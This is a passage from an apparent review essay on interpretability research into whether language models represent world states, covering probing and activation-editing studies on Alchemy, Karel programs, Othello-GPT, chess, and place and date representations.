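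The researchers used BART and T5, two language models that had learned from large collections of ordinary text, and trained them further to continue the Alchemy or TextWorld texts. Both models read the whole text before they write anything. Their representation of the words "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect instructions that come later, and the Alchemy probe tries to read the beaker's final contents from those opening words. It gives each possible state s the score

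score(s) = e(s) · (Wh + b)

and picks the highest. Here h is the average of the activations for the words that introduce the beaker, and e(s) is the model's own average representation of a sentence that describes the state s, such as "the first beaker has 1 red". Training adjusts only W and b.

The table shows how often the probe got everything right about a single beaker, object or pair of objects, and how often it got the whole situation right.

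| Source | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Model trained only on the task's texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
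| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Rule: most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

Most of the advantage came from training on ordinary text rather than on text about beakers and rooms. The lead over the baselines looks small for single beakers because nearly two thirds of them end up as they began. For beakers whose contents had changed, the probe on BART was right about 55% of the time, while a rule that predicts no change is always wrong.

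The probe still made many mistakes, especially in longer texts. On BART, it got 11% of the beakers wrong after one instruction and 33% after four. In 63% of its errors it predicted that the beaker was empty, and in the rest it predicted the initial contents. A model that marked a beaker as empty whenever an instruction mentioned draining it would get some of the changed beakers right without tracking amounts, and none of the baselines tests for such a rule. Some errors may come from the probe rather than from BART. When Li and colleagues trained a full text generator to write out the final situation from BART's representations, it got all the beakers right in 53.5% of texts, compared with 0% for a random network.

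In TextWorld, the probe on BART did worst on facts that depend on several distant sentences. It got compass directions between rooms wrong 11.8% of the time, but whether something was locked only 0.5% of the time. The researchers also tested where the models store this information. In Alchemy, the probe could tell almost nothing about a beaker from words about a different one. In TextWorld, a probe on T5 that had to read facts about one object from mentions of another, such as facts about a chest from the words "old key", scored 93.2%, compared with 94.6% using the right words. Information about the situation was spread over much of the text in T5, so the probe had not found a separate record for each object.

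The probe's success also depended on e(s), the model's own representation of a sentence about the outcome. The researchers also tried describing each possible state with numbers for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour. Accuracy on BART then fell to 45.7%, worse than assuming that nothing changes, even though they trained a small network to convert those numbers. The probe therefore found a match between a story and a sentence about how it turned out. Piantadosi and Hill would expect such relations between representations. Bender and Koller could accept them too, since the story and the sentence are both language.

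To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers. In the first text, the first beaker was completely drained at the end, and in the second text, the second beaker was. They took the model's representations of the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. No text had produced this combination, but if the representations encode what the beakers contain, it represents both beakers as empty. The model should then avoid any instruction that uses either beaker.

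| Representations | BART: continuations that fit two empty beakers | T5: continuations that fit two empty beakers |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 57.7% | 75.4% |

Without any edit, 87% to 96% of the continuations fitted the model's input text, so the edit worked imperfectly but had a large effect in the predicted direction. The edit may have carried over the information that the beaker was empty, or only that an instruction had drained it. Draining half of a beaker would distinguish these possibilities, because pouring from it would still make sense.

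### A language of true and false

BART and T5 were trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and nobody could search it for everything it reveals about pouring and draining. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) instead used an artificial language in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, so they knew exactly what the training text contained.

The language consists of T (true), F (false), brackets and the signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). The meaning of a sentence is its truth value. Every line of the training text is an equation between two sentences with the same value, such as

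(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

where both sides are false. T and F never stand alone as sentences, so no line gives a sentence's value outright. Wu and colleagues chose equations because of earlier theoretical work by Merrill and others. It had proved that a learner who can ask whether two expressions mean the same can master any language in which each expression has the same meaning in every context.

The researchers trained two networks of about 87 million parameters on hundreds of millions of equations. One, built like GPT-2, learned to predict the next symbol, and the other, built like RoBERTa, learned to fill in hidden symbols. They then used a probe to predict whether two new sentences had the same value. The probe scored 50% on random networks, the same as guessing.

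Whether the first network learned the language depended on which equations it saw.

| Equations in the training text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| All four | 98.8% |

The network failed without the equations a = a and b = b, even though they look uninformative. They seem to help by showing what the equals sign means.

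The probe results alone would have been misleading about the second network, which could clearly work out truth values but did not represent them in a form that these probes could detect. A simple probe scored 50.1%, and a more elaborate one 63.8%. But when the researchers gave the network a new sentence followed by an incomplete one, as in "= (T ∧ _)", it filled the gap correctly 95.4% of the time.

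Even the successful networks learned only which sentences go together. Suppose we swap T with F and ∧ with ∨ throughout the training text. The equation above becomes (F ∨ T) = (T ∧ T), which also holds, as does every other equation in the text. Because the grammar uses T as often as F and ∧ as often as ∨, the swapped text would look just like the original, so a network could not learn from the text which value is truth. For Piantadosi and Hill, the network has learned the roles of the symbols, and this is most of what meaning is. For Bender and Koller, the missing link to truth would be something that form cannot supply. Wu and colleagues chose the first view in advance by counting a model as understanding a language if it can work out relations such as sameness of meaning.

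They then changed the language so that meaning depended on context. The sentences looked the same, but (¬T) now turned every T into F in the expression it was joined to, and (¬F) did the reverse. Ordinarily ((¬T) ∨ T) is true, because its second half is true. In the changed language the second T counts as false, so the whole sentence is false. The simple probe's accuracy on the GPT-2 type of network fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. When that network filled gaps itself, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to an average of 91.1%, but varied widely between the five kinds of gap. The other network's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 50.4%.

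English depends on context in a similar way. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing it of Clark Kent. After verbs such as "believe" and "want", replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. Wu and colleagues generated pairs of sentences to test for this. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, since she may not know that he went to space.

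Probes on GPT-2 XL and BERT-large distinguished equivalent sentence pairs from non-equivalent ones with 100% accuracy, but a probe can do this just by detecting a verb like "wants". The researchers therefore joined two clauses in every sentence, one with such a verb and one without, so that equivalence depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4% on GPT-2 XL and 51.0% on BERT-large.

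The drop shows that the perfect score came from a surface cue, but not that the models failed to represent the difference. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this and a comparison of sentence similarity that the models cannot fully capture the meaning of natural language. The same kind of simple probe scored 50.1% on a network that could do its task. Further training on more than 10,000 labelled examples eventually brought accuracy on the joined sentences close to 100%, but the researchers point out that the models may have found another shortcut. The two models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

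### A robot in a grid

Computer programs have an exact meaning, which is what happens when they run. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023, later revised) uses programs for a robot called Karel. Karel moves around an 8 by 8 grid with five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, pickMarker and putMarker. Markers are objects that Karel can leave on a square or collect. If an obstacle is in the way, Karel stays where it is.

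Each training text gave five pairs of starting and final grids, then a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. The grids were written as text, one symbol per square. The training set had 500,000 such texts, with random programs of six to ten commands. The texts did not include the grids produced partway through a program. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next symbol from this text alone. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

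The researchers recorded the model's activations as it wrote a program, and ran the program on the starting grids. They trained probes on the activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They combined the three accuracies into one score. A linear probe scored 63.2%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

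Much of this computation might have happened in the probe rather than the model. If the model kept only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, the probe could still learn to run the program, because its training labels give the robot's position after each command. Control tasks with random labels cannot test for this, because they destroy the regular link between a program and its result. Jin and Rinard kept that link but changed what the commands mean.

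| Command | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|
| move | move | turn left |
| turnRight | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn right | turn right |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | turn left |

The test works as follows.

1. Keep the programs that the model wrote and the activations recorded along the way.
2. Run the same programs with the new meanings, which gives new positions and directions.
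3. Train a new probe to predict these from the old activations.
4. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

If the robot starts facing north, the program "turnRight, move" takes it one square to the east, facing east. With left and right swapped, it ends up one square to the west, facing west. With all the commands changed, it moves one square north and then turns to face west. A probe that works from a list of commands should learn all three sets of rules about equally well. But if the model represents where the robot really is, the original rules should be easier to learn, because the probe only has to read off the answer.

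| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes scored highest with the original meanings every time, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the robot's state. The control also exposed a misleading result from early in training, when the model answered every task with nine pickMarker commands in a row. The probes scored high at that stage because the state of a robot that never moves is easy to predict, and they did just as well with left and right swapped.

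Neither comparison is decisive, however. With left and right swapped, the robot's path is a mirror image of the original unless it meets an obstacle. A probe that can read the true position can therefore often work out the mirrored one, so a drop of about two points for the larger probes is hard to interpret. With all the commands changed, the drop is larger, but the task is also harder, because four of the five commands now turn the robot, up from two. Even a probe with a perfect list of commands might need more examples to learn that. But Jin and Rinard found hardly any gap between the original and the changed meanings midway through training, and the gap grew only as the model learned to write correct programs. A difference in difficulty alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

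The resulting grids also complicate the comparison because they show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. The model's input therefore contains part of the answer for the original probe and none for the new ones. In another experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced these grids with empty ones and had the model process the programs from their dataset. For the state one command earlier, swapping left and right lowered the score by less than one point with every probe, while changing all the commands lowered it by 5 to 15 points. The model had never seen such input in training, so this doesn't prove that the resulting grids caused the earlier gap. But it leaves the fully changed set of commands as the main evidence, despite its difference in difficulty.

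Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model was recalling states it had seen. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never showed the result of a program with five or fewer. The probe with two hidden layers was still right about the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after one to five commands, and 88% after six. Its accuracy on position fell steadily from 93% after one command to 75% after five, as one would expect if small errors add up. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 52% after five commands to 60% after six, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign that the model also recalls some states.

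The study did not involve editing the model's activations, so it does not show that the model uses the robot's position to choose its next command. Researchers have made such edits in models trained on board-game moves.

### What the training text supplied

Bender and Koller also imagined a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and argued that it could not learn what the programs do. They define the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. By that definition, Jin and Rinard's texts contained five samples of each program's meaning, so the result does not contradict Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

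The Karel result does count against a further claim by Bender and Koller about unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They conceded that code can include such tests, but thought a learner would need a human developer to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Nobody did this for the Karel model, which learned how the grids and commands relate just by predicting the next symbol. The equations that Wu and colleagues used play a similar role to unit tests, and their networks also had to discover what the equals sign was for.

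Whether this carries over to ordinary language depends on how much ordinary text resembles these training sets. Recipes, stories and accident reports describe actions together with their results, and dictionaries state which expressions mean the same. But such text is far less systematic than five worked examples per program, and writers don't follow each sentence with a statement that it is equivalent to itself. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a network could still learn the language if only 1% of its training text, for example, had the helpful form. The beaker experiment comes closest to ordinary language, because most of what the probe could read came from training on ordinary text, but its situations involve only seven beakers and three kinds of action.

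None of these results would satisfy someone who holds that understanding requires contact with the world. In the working sense of understanding, Li and colleagues have the stronger evidence that models use their representations, because editing those representations changed what the models wrote. Jin and Rinard have the stronger evidence that a representation extends to cases absent from the training text.

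## Othello and chess: probing for the state of the board

Board games are a clean test of whether a network represents the situation behind a text. The network reads only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The texts about Karel the robot, by contrast, included grids showing its starting and final positions. A short program can compute the true position after any list of moves, so researchers always have correct labels for a probe. There are also far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all.

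### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the list of moves does not include these changes.

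*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move in Othello. The network has eight layers and 512 activations per move. It treats each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc as a word, and its weights start out random, so it begins with no information about which squares are neighbours. The researchers trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

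On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random games. An untrained network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time.

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a network on another 20 million random games, none of which started with C5. Othello has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data. The network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen. It cannot have recalled those games, but it could have relied on patterns that hold for particular rows and diagonals, because these occur whatever the opening.

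### Reading and editing the board

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error each probe reached at any layer. Always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

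The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The probe with a hidden layer did much better, but like the probes on the Karel model, it might work out the answer itself from a record of the moves. Its poor result on the untrained network is evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because a trained network might record the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

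Better evidence comes from editing the network's activations. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the researchers want the network to continue the game as if the disc were black. They proceed as follows.

1. Work out which moves would be legal if E6 were black.
2. Adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reads E6 as black.
3. Let the network compute its next layer from the edited activations, then adjust that layer too, because it partly restores the original colour. Continue to the last layer.
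4. Compare the network's most probable moves with the moves that are legal on the changed board.

Each small step computes

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the changed board and L measures how far the prediction is from B′. The number α sets the size of the step.

If N moves are legal on the changed board, Li and colleagues take the network's top N moves and count as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The unreachable positions cannot have appeared in training, so the network's moves must depend on the board that the probe reads. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, whereas the flexible maps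 that can make swaps succeed even in untrained networks are trained on the outcome of the swaps.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that earlier linear probes had failed on Othello-GPT because of how the discs were labelled. The failure had suggested that the network encodes the board in a complicated way. The paper took the network trained on random games and relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

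A short calculation shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a network has an activation m that is 1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's, and another, t, that is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| | Own disc (m = 1) | Opponent's disc (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move (t = 1) | black | white |
| White to move (t = −1) | white | black |

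A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m, but one for colour would need numbers a, b and c such that am + bt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cells require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cells require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No such numbers exist, even though the network contains all the information needed and a probe with a hidden layer could combine it.

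| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75% is roughly what a probe would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the discs on the rest. About 53% of squares are empty, and guessing right on half of the others adds about 23 points. Always choosing each square's most common state at that stage of the game scored 61.8%.

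The new labels also made it simpler to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. When they changed a disc's colour, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they removed a disc, it made 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

They warn that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" when they choose what to probe for. Black and white seem the obvious labels to a person, and a researcher who tried only those might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. They give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would do poorly, even though the network represents the squared distance, which is the quantity that the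 law of gravity uses.

Separate evidence supports the new labels. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, drew only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's. This helps answer the possible objection that someone who tries enough sets of labels will eventually find one that works.

### Many local rules

A person could work out the position after 40 moves by setting up the four central discs and playing the moves in order, turning over the trapped discs each time. Othello-GPT may instead have learned many local rules that each cover a particular case. To invent an example, one rule might be that a disc on D3 usually still has its original colour if nobody has since played next to it. If the network had enough of these rules, a probe could read nearly the whole board even though the network had no general procedure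 for updating it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites a 2024 online post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, in support of a fragmented world model. Nikankin and colleagues also used the phrase "bag of heuristics" to describe how language models do arithmetic.

The network's depth is one reason to take this reading seriously. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about as many layers as moves to update the board one move at a time. A game has up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must work out the board in some other way, though not necessarily from local rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions theoretical work showing that shallow networks of this type can represent any system with a finite number of states,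 but training may not find such a solution. A further hint comes from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on an Othello network with a single layer.

If the network derives its moves from the board, it should compute the board first. Nanda and colleagues also tested this, by finding the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From around move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

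A shortcut would explain this. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may need little more information than which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But it still seems to use the board, because editing its representation of the board in the second half of games reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and refines it using the board in later ones.

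The local-rules reading is compatible with the probing results, because the local rules could produce the board that the probe finds, and the network could then use that board to choose a move. It is still uncertain whether the rules cover every position or only the kinds that are common in training.

### Comparing models with each other

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on a probe, because a probe can pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how the information about different squares fits together. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. When trained on more than 20 million random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, far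 higher than expected from their single-move results.

They then tested whether different models represent the same games in similar ways. They recorded the last-layer representations F₁ and F₂ of two models for the same lists of moves and looked for a matrix W that turns one into the other:

W* = argmin ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

In one version of the test, they learned W from 1,000 games, using labels that showed which representations belonged together. In another, the program had to match the representations without these labels. After the mapping, the average cosine similarity between the two models' representations was between 69% and 97%, where 100% means they point in exactly the same direction.

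Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That is hard to accept, because they compared the models with each other and not with the board. Two models trained on the same games could also become similar by learning the same shortcuts. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. If models that make illegal moves this often have similar representations, the similarity can't be a sign that they have learned the rules.

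They also found that a model's representation of a square was often closest to that of a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models learned something about the board's layout from move lists alone. But players often place discs next to recent ones, so nearby squares may also appear close together in the lists. Static word embeddings could pick up that kind of pattern.

### Chess games designed to cause mistakes

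Average error rates can hide gaps in a model's knowledge if the positions that expose them are rare. Balogh and Jelasity therefore searched for such positions in chess. They trained 24 GPT-2-style models, each with 86 million parameters, on 500,000 to 16 million games. Some games consisted of random legal moves, and others came from people or chess programs. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

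In the test, an attacking program plays white against the model and always makes legal moves itself.

1. Start from ten moves of a training game.
2. For each legal white move, find the illegal reply to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Play the white move for which that probability is greatest.
4. Let the model reply with its most probable move, and repeat until it breaks a rule or the game ends.

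If s is the game so far, W(s) is the set of legal moves and M is the probability that the model gives to a reply, the attacker plays the move a in W(s) with the highest value of

f(a) = max M(b | s, a), over all replies b that are illegal after a

The researchers compared this attack with four other ways of choosing white's moves. The table shows how often two models failed in 1,000 games. Both were trained on 10 million random games, and one was also trained to predict the state of the board through a linear probe on its last layer.

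| White's move | Ordinary training | Training with board probe |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model finds most probable | 17.2% | 19.2% |
| The one the model finds least probable | 51.6% | 39.4% |
| The one that causes the largest error in the board probe | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| The one most likely to draw an illegal reply | 97.2% | 97.6% |

On ordinary test games, these two models made legal moves 99.86% and 99.85% of the time. The failures in the table include cases where the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. These cases made up about half of the failures caused by the strongest attack on the first model. For most of the other models, the large majority of failures were illegal moves.

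Models trained on human games at first seemed more reliable. The strongest attack succeeded in just under 40% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games. But when the researchers began with random legal moves instead of familiar openings, its success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. They conclude that the model had seemed reliable because its moves steered games towards positions like those in its training data.

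Many models also failed once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in training. The rules don't depend on the number of moves, so Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. The design of GPT-2 may be partly responsible, since Llama-type models sometimes continued to make legal moves beyond that point.

### When the probe knows better than the model

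The chess study also gives reason to doubt that models use the board state that probes recover. If a model used it to choose moves, positions that cause probe errors should also lead the model to make more illegal moves. But the model made fewer illegal moves when white's moves were chosen to cause probe errors than when they were chosen at random. Training a model to report the board raised the probe's accuracy to a figure that rounds to 100%, but that model made illegal moves as often as the one without this training.

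Balogh and Jelasity then examined the illegal moves the model made when white was trying to confuse the probe. For the model with ordinary training, only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For the model trained with the probe, it was 5%. In most cases, then, the model made an illegal move even though its last layer contained enough information to rule it out.

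The researchers conclude that the board plays no causal role in the predictions of most of their models. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they probed only the last layer, where a model may already have computed its move and no longer need the board. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from BERT, the damage also depended heavily on the layer. The successful edits to Othello-GPT changed several layers, starting well before the last. The chess study did not edit the model's record of the board, so it can't show what changing that record in the middle of the network would do. It does show that a model can carry a nearly perfect record of the board without playing according to it.

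### Models that predict well without a coherent world

Vafa and colleagues had already explained in 2024 why a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. They imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and a model that picks a column at random. Any move is legal while no column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, that is true of more than 99% of positions, so the model almost always makes a legal move despite having no information about the board.

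They propose two tests based on longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, it should recognise continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other. They measure how many of these it finds as

recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|

where B is the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the list s₁ but not after s₂. L(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after s, and L(s₁) \ L(s₂) contains those it accepts after s₁ only. The random Connect-4 model accepts everything after both lists, so its recall is 0.

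In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next turn in directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were possible, the models usually found the shortest route, and their representations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that could not exist, and the models' routes failed when the researchers forced them to take detours. The researchers also found that Othello models could do very well on standard measures and still be far from having a coherent model of the game. Balogh and Jelasity report that the models trained on random games came closer to one than those trained on games between skilled players.

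A later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model brings to a new task. For Othello, the researchers assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board position, trained the model further on a few lists of moves with these labels, and had it predict the labels of other lists. They repeated this with many random assignments and measured two probabilities:

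R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = P(different predictions | different boards)

A model that represents a game by its board should score high on both measures. The Othello models did this only weakly. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, so they treated different boards with the same legal moves as alike. In the same study, a model that predicted the orbits of planets accurately was trained on a few examples to predict the forces between them, and its predictions implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense.

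This result is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT. A network may work out the board in its middle layers and then keep mainly the legal moves, since these are all it has to predict. Further training would then build most easily on the legal moves. But the result weakens the case for understanding in the working sense, which requires that a representation help with new questions. The Othello models' representations helped little when the new question was about the board itself.

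### Knowing the position and knowing the rules

Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can tell which moves are legal in a given position and how each move changes the board. The edits to Othello-GPT are strong evidence that the network has something like the first ability, because its moves followed the edited board even in positions that no game can reach. The edits are not evidence that it can work out how a move changes the board, because the researchers made them at the latest move and checked only the next prediction. They did not test whether the network would turn over the right discs several moves later.

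The probe's accuracy on new games is the evidence that the network can follow such changes. The probe is right about 99.6% of squares, but a board has 64 squares, so if the errors were independent, nearly a quarter of all boards would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, and some may come from the probe rather than the network. Even so, high average accuracy can't distinguish a network with many good local rules from one with a single procedure that works for every position.

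A blindfold chess player who knows the rules may also make an illegal move after losing track of a piece. Balogh and Jelasity therefore sorted their models' errors by what could have caused them. Moving a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, shows that the model has the position wrong. Moving a bishop along a row, or moving a piece that has to stay in place to protect the king, could come from a wrong position or from not having learned the rule. The strongest attack mostly produced these ambiguous errors. Editing the middle layers to correct the represented position could help to separate the two causes. If the illegal move then disappeared, the model had represented the position incorrectly, and if it remained, the model probably hadn't learned the rule.

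## Places and dates: the same facts decoded from simple word vectors

A city's latitude is as easy to check as a position in Othello, but it is a fact about the real world. Researchers have therefore used places and dates to test whether large language models, which learn from ordinary text, represent the world that the text describes. Linear probes can recover places and dates from a language model with surprising accuracy. They can also recover much of this information from static word embeddings, which reflect only which words appear near each other.

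### An atlas inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama 2. They collected about 187,000 names and headlines, each with a known position or date. They took the world places from a database built from Wikipedia and kept only those whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures in the collection had died between 1000 BC and AD 2000.

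For each name, they recorded the activations for its last word or piece of a word at every layer. They then trained a ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts numbers instead of labels. It finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training names. R² again measures the fit, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. It is calculated from squared errors, and a probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

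| Dataset | Names | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

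A probe with a hidden layer improved R² by at most 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. If the model only recorded which country each place is in, the probe could learn every country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels and put each place in the middle of its country. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, where chance is 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to get the missing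 country's relative position right but not its absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and they accept that it may have a hierarchy of group labels that don't follow national borders.

Soon afterwards, Gary Marcus objected in *muddles about models* that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. He pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered geography from text with older techniques. Gurnee and Tegmark had also cited such work, but noted that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Measuring how much the language model adds required running the older techniques on the same names.

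### Vectors built from word counts

Static word embeddings such as GloVe and Word2Vec come from how often each pair of words appears close together in a large collection of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that these methods in effect give each pair of words i and j a score of about

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

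where P_ij is the probability of finding the words together, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word alone. For example, suppose "Austin" makes up one word in 1,000, and "Texas" and "Norway" one in 500 each. By chance, "Austin" would then appear with either of them in two of every million pairs. If it appears with "Texas" in 40 and with "Norway" in one, the scores are log 20 ≈ 3.0 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7. These numbers are invented. The method then compresses the whole table of scores into a few hundred numbers per word, so words that keep similar company get similar vectors.

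Once the embeddings are trained, each word is simply looked up in a list, with no layers that could use the surrounding words to determine whether "Austin" is a city or a man.

Karkada and colleagues also explain why a linear probe should find coordinates in such vectors. They assume that the score for two months, years or places depends only on how far apart they are. For evenly spaced items, they prove that the vectors then consist of waves. The months form a circle, with month t at

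(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

and faster, weaker waves in the remaining numbers. Years form an open curve made of similar waves. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can read off the year. The 48 contiguous US states are not evenly spaced, but a calculation that used only the distances between them produced patterns resembling those in word embeddings and in a language model.

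The text doesn't even need to mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues deleted the score for every pair of months from a table based on Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The many other seasonal words, such as "ski", which appears more with "December" than with "August", were enough to reconstruct the calendar.

### The same probes on static embeddings

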